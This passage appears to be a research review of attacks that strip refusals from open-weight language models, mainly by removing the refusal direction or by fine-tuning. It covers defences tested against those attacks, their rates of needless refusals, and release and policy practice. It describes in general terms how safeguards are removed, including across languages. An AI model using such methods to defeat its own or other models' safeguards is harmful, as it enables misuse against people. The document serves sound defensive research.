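If each opening word has its own axis, each σ² is the number of refusals that begin with the corresponding word. The stable rank is then 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", 1.25 if 80% do, and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four opening words.

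In experiments with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank inside the network, and removing a single direction then worked less well. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one very small model, and the experiments did not test an attack that removes several directions.

Training for robustness can also have the opposite effect. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model with two versions trained to withstand noise, one in its internal activations and the other in its input. They expected the internal noise to disperse refusal. The table shows how much of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts the two main components explained, and how often each model refused 520 harmful requests after the researchers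 removed its own refusal direction.

| Model | Variation in two components (%) | Refusals after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54 | 20.4 |
| Trained with internal noise | 74 | 16.9 |
| Trained with input noise | 49 | 38.1 |

Training with internal noise concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this made the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction, but it differed from the ordinary model by only 3.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The model trained with input noise kept far more refusals than the ordinary model, a difference too large to be chance. Its refusal was only slightly less concentrated than the ordinary model's, so something other than the number of dimensions probably made it more robust.

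Spreading refusal over more directions also does not guarantee protection against edits that don't use directions, such as the one that removed nearly all of Gemma 4's refusals. Young compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models in November 2026 and found that refusals were not consistently harder to remove from the newer ones.

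## Training models to keep refusing after removal

Several research groups have trained models to keep refusing after an edit. In the groups' own tests, the best of these defences preserved more than 90% of refusals after the refusal direction was removed. At least one defence did much worse when other researchers tested it. None of the studies reports results after removal in languages other than English.

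### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse with short stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They trained models to give a neutral overview of the topic, refuse explicitly, and then add a short ethical reason. For example, when asked about faking email addresses for phishing, a model trained this way explains what email spoofing is before it declines.

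GPT-4o wrote refusals of this kind for 4,289 harmful prompts, and the researchers added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The method needs no special objective. Standard fine-tuning makes each token of the example answer more probable:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the request, yₜ is the token at position *t* of the answer, and *π* is the probability the model gives that token. With longer refusals, training acts on many varied tokens instead of a few that hardly change.

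The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Original after removal | Defended | Defended after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 20.7 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100 | 96.7 |

The test was reasonably demanding because, for each defended model, the researchers computed new directions and chose the one that removed the most refusals while leaving the answers mostly coherent. A second judge gave similar figures, but its rate for the smallest model was 7.4 points lower, which exceeds the maximum difference of 4 points stated in the paper.

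The study has no comparison model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the benefit could come from the extra safety training. That training probably explains only a small part of the benefit. In a separate experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model further on ordinary refusals, and attack success after removal fell only from 92.5% to 83.5%. Labunets's finding that varied openings make removal less effective is also consistent with the idea that wording matters.

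The defence lowered scores on the MMLU exam by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removing the refusal direction then damaged the defended models more than the originals. Llama 2 lost another 4.6 points, and about 11% of its answers became incoherent. This helps the defender because an attacker ends up with a worse model. But Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure how often the defended models refuse harmless requests, and they acknowledge that users may find the explanations tedious.

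### Refusing while the direction is missing

Another approach is to remove the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, published an early version. They had found that several kinds of deceptive prompt work partly by pushing activations away from the refusal direction, much as ablation does. Their objective was

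loss = −p · E[log π(y | x, direction removed)] − (1 − p) · E[log π(y | x)] − E[log π(y′ | x′)]

where *E* is an average over training examples, *x* is a harmful request, *y* is a refusal and *p* is the probability of removing the direction. The first term is large if the model stops refusing when the direction is missing. The last term covers harmless requests *x′* with helpful answers *y′*, and keeps the model from refusing everything. Because activations change as the model learns, the researchers recomputed the direction every few steps.

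Xie and colleagues instead computed the direction once, before training, and removed it at random places in the network:

x′ = x − q m (r·x) r

Training ablates the refusal direction from an activation *x* only when two random factors both equal 1: *q*, which varies by layer, and *m*, which varies by layer and token. Each is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so at *p* = 0.5 the direction is removed from about a quarter of the activations. Some training examples also begin with part of a harmful answer, and the model has to return to refusing after it.

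The table gives attack success rates in percent. The two studies used different prompts and judges, which may be why the original Llama 3 model has such different rates.

| Study and model | Original | Original after removal | Defended | Defended after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 10.4 | 53.3 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 85.6 | 5.8 | 21.1 |
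| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 7B | 28.7 | 92.8 | 5.2 | 18.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 2.4 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Xie and colleagues' defended Llama 2 model gave no harmful answers when they removed the refusal direction computed from the original model. Attack success rose to 36.9% when they instead removed a new direction computed from the defended model. An attacker who has the defended weights can compute a new direction, so the higher figure is the relevant one. It also represents a much smaller reduction in attack success than the roughly 95% the paper claims overall.

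In the same study, needless refusals increased with protection. The researchers trained Llama 3 with different values of *p* and tested it on 200 harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse by mistake.

| Probability *p* | Attack success after removal (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
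| 1 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Protection appears abruptly between 0.3 and 0.5, and higher values mostly add needless refusals. The paper does not give the original model's rate of needless refusals on these prompts, so it is unclear how many the defence adds. Across the four defended models, including Mistral, needless refusals ranged from 8.5% to 30.5%. MMLU scores changed by less than one point, but ratings of conversation quality fell in all four models, including a drop from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10 in Llama 3. Ordinary refusal training also lowered these ratings, so removing the direction during training is not the only cause.

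Yu and colleagues report smaller side effects. Their Llama and Gemma models answered about as many harmless test prompts as before, while the share Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether two safeguards against harmful fine-tuning also resist removal of the refusal direction. One offered little resistance. On one benchmark, the attack success rate after removal was 85% for the original Llama 3.1 8B model, 73% with a safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, and 26% with one that trains the model against simulated fine-tuning. These rates are high partly because an attack counted as successful if any of many edited versions of the model answered the prompt. The 26% figure also makes the second safeguard look more dependable than it is, since the paper reports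 both 33% and 77% for what should be the same test on another benchmark.

The researchers then added simulated abliteration to the training, which reduced the success of removal and related attacks by 10% to 20%. This is a much more modest claim than the other two groups made.

### Hiding the direction

In *INSEP*, a JPMorgan Chase study, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent attackers from finding the refusal direction with the usual method, which takes the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Their training brings the two kinds of prompts together along that direction while requiring the model to answer as before.

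They measure how far apart the two groups are by

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances within each group. If the averages are 8 and 2 and both variances are 1, *d* is 36/2 = 18. Moving the averages to 5.1 and 4.9 reduces it to 0.02. Halving every activation would not help, because the squared gap and the variances would all shrink to a quarter of their size and *d* would still be 18. The model therefore has to mix the groups, and cannot lower the score just by making its activations smaller.

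The full objective is

loss = λ₁ d/d₀ + λ₂R + λ₃C + λ₄P

Here d₀ is the separation before training, and each λ sets the weight of one term. *R* rises if the model's original refusals become less likely, and *C* rises if its original answers to harmless requests become less likely. *P* rises if the model fails to refuse after an opening such as "Sure, here is". Without these terms, the model could mix the two groups by no longer reacting to harm at all. At each step, the method also picks the prompts that are still easiest to separate, so that training concentrates on what an attacker could still use.

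In a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, a randomly chosen harmful prompt lay further along the refusal direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, about the rate expected by chance. Another direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Removing it did not make the trained model comply, so that direction probably reflects the content of the prompts more than the decision to refuse.

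Brugere and colleagues tested eight models against five attacks. Four edit the weights, and the fifth makes the model begin its answer with words of agreement. The table gives each model's harm score, from 0 to 100, after the most damaging attack, and the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused without any attack.

| Model | Harm, original | Harm, defended | Needless refusals, original | Needless refusals, defended |
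|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.2 | 14.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 80.6 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84.7 | 12.9 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.3 | 37.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.7 | 17.1 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.3 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.0 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 92.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 |

Harm fell sharply in every model, though Mistral remained fairly vulnerable. Needless refusals rose in all eight models and about doubled in the three largest. MMLU scores held steady in four models and fell by 3.3 to 3.8 points in Mistral and the three largest, so the side effects seem to be greater in bigger models.

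*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) presents another way to hide the refusal direction. According to Brugere and colleagues, the method replaces the activations behind refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the later parts of the network to recognise them. Muhamed and colleagues instead add a strong decoy signal, so that an attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. Their defence appeared in September 2026, too late to be included in the JPMorgan comparison.

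### Later tests and stronger attacks

Brugere and colleagues also rebuilt three of the earlier defences and attacked them the same way they attacked their own. The table shows harm scores averaged over the eight models (seven for Truong's method) and the percentage of direct answers for the worst-performing model. An answer counts as direct if it addresses the question instead of evading it.

| Defence | Harm after standard removal | Average harm over five attacks | Direct answers, worst model |
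|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 49.9 | 97.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 64.3 | 58.6 | 97.2 |
| Kuo and colleagues | 36.8 | 35.2 | 67.1 |
| Truong | 12.6 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| Brugere and colleagues | 8.0 | 8.3 | 93.5 |

The 2024 method did worse than no defence. Xie and colleagues had already found something similar in Llama 3, where attack success after removal was 75.8% when they recomputed the direction during training, as the 2024 method does. Truong's method does well when judged only on harm, but with it the smallest Gemma model produced mostly gibberish or irrelevant text. Such answers count as safe in a harm score, so a defence can score well by breaking the model.

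This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. The researchers had to rebuild all three from their papers and trained the 2024 method on different data. They also tested the method from Kuo and colleagues alone, although it was meant to supplement other safeguards. Tuning the settings brought Truong's method much closer to INSEP on one Qwen model. The comparison did not include extended refusals or the random-removal method of Xie and colleagues, so their striking results have not yet been tested this way.

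Stronger attacks also weakened INSEP. When the attacker searched more widely for a direction in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the worst harm score rose to 32.8, compared with 79.5 for the original model under the same attack. A slower version of the training lowered that score to 13.3. A short round of harmful fine-tuning removed nearly all the protection: the harm score was 71.7, compared with 72.7 for the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a direction against the defended model, and they say their method makes attacks harder but not impossible.

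### Safety material in pretraining

The defences above all modify a finished chat model. Safety pretraining instead changes the text from which the model first learns language. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers can filter out unsafe text, rewrite it as educational or cautionary material, label harmful passages and add dialogues that contain refusals. If ideas about harm appear throughout training, refusal may depend less on one direction.

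Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues tested this in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (October 2025), using published versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each version used a different mixture of these materials, so the materials can be compared in models of the same size. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after removing a refusal direction. They report the outcomes mainly in charts.

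| Pretraining material | Refusal of harmful prompts after removal |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Only text rated safe | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten text | Fell sharply from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rewritten text, with harm labels | Fell only slightly |
| Safe and rewritten text, with refusal dialogues | Fell less than without the dialogues |
| All of these | Changed least and stayed high |

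Testing a model only before removal is not enough to show whether it will keep refusing afterward. The version trained on rewritten text without labels or refusals refused the most harmful prompts before removal, then lost many of those refusals. The paper describes refusal-only training as the most fragile approach, but none of the six versions used refusal dialogues alone, and adding these dialogues to rewritten text made removal less effective.

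The edit may have been too weak to show how robust the best version is. Qwen 3 14B refused no less often after the edit, yet Brugere and colleagues later measured a harm score of 64.7 after removing the refusal direction from the same model with the standard method. With only 50 harmful prompts, small differences between versions could also be due to chance. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low in every version, but the study did not test general ability.

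The results depended heavily on which judge counted the refusals. Two people labelled 200 answers and agreed on 195. GPT-5's refusal counts correlated with theirs at 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the open model GLM-4 and 0.75 for a keyword rule. The correlation was negative for the open model gpt-oss. These correlations compare totals for each model, so errors on individual answers could cancel out and go unnoticed.

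As judges, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 counted nearly all responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that GPT-5 marked as compliant. With either as the only judge, every version would have seemed robust to removal. Agnihotri and colleagues used GPT-5 for their main results.

### Languages tested

Of these studies, only the one by Xie and colleagues measured a defence separately in other languages. They used 440 translated harmful prompts in each of Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, without adding training data for these languages. In Llama 3, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 20–29% to below 1% in all five languages. The highest rate for any defended model was 5.9%, for Mistral in Marathi and Malayalam.

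However, the paper does not say the researchers removed the refusal direction in this test, and the figures suggest they did not. The original Llama 3 model's rates of 20% to 29% are far below the 92.5% it reached in English after removal. The test also left out harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request in Tamil would have had a perfect score.

Abu Shairah and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, and Brugere and colleagues report tests only in English. The JPMorgan researchers translated harmful training prompts into Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but only to translate them back into English with more varied wording. Agnihotri and colleagues do not state the language of their prompts.

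Yu and colleagues also used English benchmarks, but some of their attacks made the defended Llama model answer in other languages. In one case, it apologised in Italian and then supplied code for attacking a web application. They noticed that the model was less likely to refuse when answering in languages other than English, and they recommend computing the refusal direction from more linguistically varied instructions.

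A defence trained in English will probably carry over to other languages at least partly. In safety-aligned languages, refusal depends on a direction shared with English, so whatever the model learns to use instead may also be shared. When Krasnodębska and colleagues restored refusal in edited Llama models, training on English refusals also reduced harmful answers in all twelve European languages.

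Protection could still be weaker in languages where harmful and harmless prompts separate poorly. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages often don't reach the level that triggers refusal, even in unmodified models. A replacement learned from English prompts might respond to them just as weakly. INSEP may also leave harmful and harmless prompts separated in German or Thai, because it mixes them along a direction computed in English.

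Partial protection seems most likely in languages such as German, while in Bashkir or Tajik there may be few refusals to protect. The fourteen-language prompts from the 2025 experiment would be a suitable test, as long as researchers also count refusals of the harmless prompts, because a defended model that refuses everything in Thai could otherwise look safe.

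## What can be relied on when weights are public

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rely on the model to keep refusing in any language. Even INSEP, the most thoroughly tested defence against removal, lost nearly all its effect after short harmful fine-tuning. A release decision therefore depends mainly on what the model could do once it no longer refuses. The cross-lingual effect matters to that decision only if it makes harm easier than other ways of removing safeguards already make it.

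### Removal compared with fine-tuning

Researchers were fine-tuning open models to remove refusals in 2023, a year before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps or fewer. Training can also undo safeguards by accident. One kind of safeguard quickly stopped working when they trained protected models further on ordinary Wikipedia text.

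The effects of fine-tuning also transfer across languages. Poppi, Yong and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples in one language weakened a model's safeguards in others. Krasnodębska and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they trained edited Llama models on English refusals and the models learned to refuse in twelve languages. Blocking ablation alone would therefore not stop a change made in one language from affecting safeguards in others.

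| | Ablation | Fine-tuning to stop refusals | Fine-tuning to add a dangerous skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Harmful and harmless prompts, no answers | Compliant answers, or a reward for complying | Specialist material, often expensive |
| Cost | Minutes of computation | Usually modest | Up to millions of dollars |
| Skill | Little, with a public script | Some experience of training models | Machine learning and the subject itself |
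| Data in each language | None where the model refuses reliably | Often none | Probably little, if users can translate |
| Refusals left | From almost none to most of them | Close to none | Close to none |
| Other abilities | Mostly small losses | Small losses if done carefully | Gains in the chosen subject |

Fine-tuning can remove refusals more thoroughly than ablation, though ablation costs less. OpenAI further trained its own open model until it refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts, and the model kept its score on a test of difficult science questions. The published edits of Gemma 4 fell short of full compliance on at least a quarter of harmful prompts. A skilled attacker with a budget would probably choose fine-tuning, which can also teach the model something new. Ablation mostly helps people who lack the skill or money to fine-tune, and many of them will download a copy that someone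 else has edited.

### How much the cross-lingual effect adds

In the 2025 experiment, removing one direction found with English prompts was enough to undo refusal in every language in which the models had refused reliably. There is a good case that this matters, because a developer needs examples, tests and people who can read the answers for each new language, while an attacker may not have to undo that work one language at a time. The person making the edit doesn't need to know any of those languages, and others can download the edited model without knowing how to edit one themselves.

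If a company in Bangkok unknowingly built a Thai chat service on an edited copy of the model, its customers would lose a safeguard that the original developer had built. Abuse, fraud and propaganda aimed at local people are also a concern, because such text translates poorly from English.

The opposing argument is that refusal never did much to stop someone who had the weights. They could fine-tune the model, force it to begin its answer with words of agreement, or ask again. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that a few repeated attempts got past this. GLM-5.2, another leading open model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set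 it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, so nobody would need to remove its refusal direction to get help with those tasks.

Even if refusal directions did not transfer between languages, an attacker could translate the prompts by machine and repeat the edit for each language. If one edit takes minutes, transfer saves the attacker about an afternoon across fourteen languages. It would save more in a language like Bashkir, where refusals are too rare to yield a usable direction, but removing those few refusals would change little.

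The second case seems clearly stronger for serious misuse by capable people, because someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack can work in English. The first case is stronger for ordinary users of edited copies and for harms that depend on the language itself. It is unclear how large that part of the risk is, because the published counts cover edited models but not who uses them or in which languages.

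The result also limits what a developer can claim. A high refusal rate in Thai in the released model gives little information about the modified copies that will circulate a week later.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss shows how a developer can decide on a release without relying on refusal. The company postponed it in July to allow more safety testing. Its research head, Aidan Clark, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

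Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the models refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) instead considers whether an attacker could train the model to a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can already do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

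The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and computing time worth millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took this role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

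In biology, much of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the estimated expert level of 20%. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level.

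Removing refusals made no difference in the hacking tests, because the original model had never refused them. Training raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Every model scored zero on simulated company networks unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

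OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field. The researchers found that another open model already matched or nearly matched the released version on most biology tests. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained version scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1. The researchers had not retrained the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

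This approach deals with most of the cross-lingual problem because it is designed on the assumption that refusals are gone. A model that answers everything but cannot give dangerous help in English is unlikely to give it in German or Thai. This reasoning does not apply to propaganda or abuse in the local language, which the study does not test.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing new releases with existing open models. If developers accept any release that scores no more than two points above the best open model available, ten releases in a row could raise the best open score by 20 points, even though each one passed. The researchers therefore recommend also looking at absolute risk. They also warn that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

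### Filtering the training text

If developers can't rely on refusal, they can try to ensure that the model has no dangerous knowledge, because ablating the refusal direction cannot add facts that the model never learned in any language.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed text about biology that could help someone plan a biological attack. A first filter searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". In the milder version, a small classifier then checked the documents flagged in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

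The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on these questions, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the harder version, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

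The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either. The models had no chat training and so no trained refusals to ablate, but they also resisted direct manipulation of their activations fairly well.

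The protection is still limited. The attack used 300 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the models, and took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find good data harder to obtain than computing power. The question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

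Filtering also fails when someone supplies the information, because the filtered models used a passage containing the answer about as well as the unfiltered ones did. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passage along with the question. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

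Filtering is also limited in the kinds of behaviour it can prevent. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. A model can learn to insult someone in Polish, for example, without seeing any rare document.

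Results from filtering the training data of larger models are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that halving, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected for its general ability. Halving a dataset may leave most facts in place, since important ones tend to appear in many documents.

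A training-data filter based on a list of English terms would miss the same facts in a Russian or Chinese paper, and a model might well learn them there and repeat them in English. Developers of multilingual models would need filters that work in every language with a substantial technical literature. O'Brien and colleagues mention the internet's many languages as one reason filtering is hard, but their experiments don't measure how much this matters.

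### What developers did in 2026

The clearest example in 2026 of a developer limiting an open model's skills came from the Chinese company Moonshot. In October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its open model Kimi K3, and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. Reuters linked the decision to growing fears of AI-driven hacking (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

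Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

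The small effect fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between facts and broader abilities. Finding a flaw in software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, and Moonshot was trying to improve those skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro also builds on Kimi K3, which may have learned the relevant material before the cuts, so the result is a weak test of filtering from the start.

Google put Gemma 4 through the same safety evaluations as its closed models, while GLM-5.2 seems to have had almost no refusals to remove in the areas that SaferAI tested. When Amazon (2026) released its open model Ergo on 1 December, it promoted the freedom to run the model on one's own hardware and customise it with one's own data. That freedom depends on the same access that ablation and fine-tuning require.

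### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones determines how soon abilities that companies now guard with filters and monitoring will be available without those safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag for early 2026 and a separate figure for cybersecurity.

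| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best US open model (Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

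These figures depend on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so estimates based on public tests may understate the gap. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

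Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* explains that the October figure for cybersecurity is based on GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later, so the gap may have narrowed since.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the strongest closed models before comparable open ones are available to everyone. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, so that time seems to be shrinking. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October, the open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

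With a gap this short, holding back one open model mostly delays the spread of an ability. The delay may still be worthwhile, but it also disadvantages people whom commercial developers serve badly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Mozilla also reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

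### What official texts ask for

Official texts increasingly treat trained refusal in open models as removable by attackers. AISI, a government body, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible with access to the weights". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when weights are public, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes, so it does not recommend that developers run any particular test.

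The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes defence in depth, a strategy that combines safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release. For a downloaded model, the developer controls only the training safeguards. The strategy therefore offers much less protection for open models than for closed ones, unless whoever hosts a copy adds the other two.

The European Union goes further than the report and asks for testing. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, including open ones. Under this chapter, safeguards should be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and deceptive prompts, and should take account of how the developer releases the model. The chapter also lists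 vulnerability to the removal of safeguards as a source of risk. Although the code does not mention ablation by name, a developer who follows it would find it hard to justify testing only the unmodified version of an open model.

The Commission's guidelines from the same month deal with people who modify a model. As a rule of thumb, they take on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

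C(modification) > C(original) / 3

This threshold makes sense for companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it leaves out nearly everyone who removes safeguards. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Because computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, the attack would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about 600. Abliteration involves no training. The original developer therefore still has the duty to foresee such changes but can no longer prevent them.

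The code is much less specific about languages. It calls for evaluations in the modalities relevant to each risk, such as text or images, but does not specify which languages to use. A developer could therefore test an altered model thoroughly, but only in English, and still meet that requirement. For weapons and hacking, English is probably the right language in which to look for the worst case. For fraud, abuse and propaganda, it would make more sense to remove the refusals first and then have native speakers judge what the model writes in each language it handles well.
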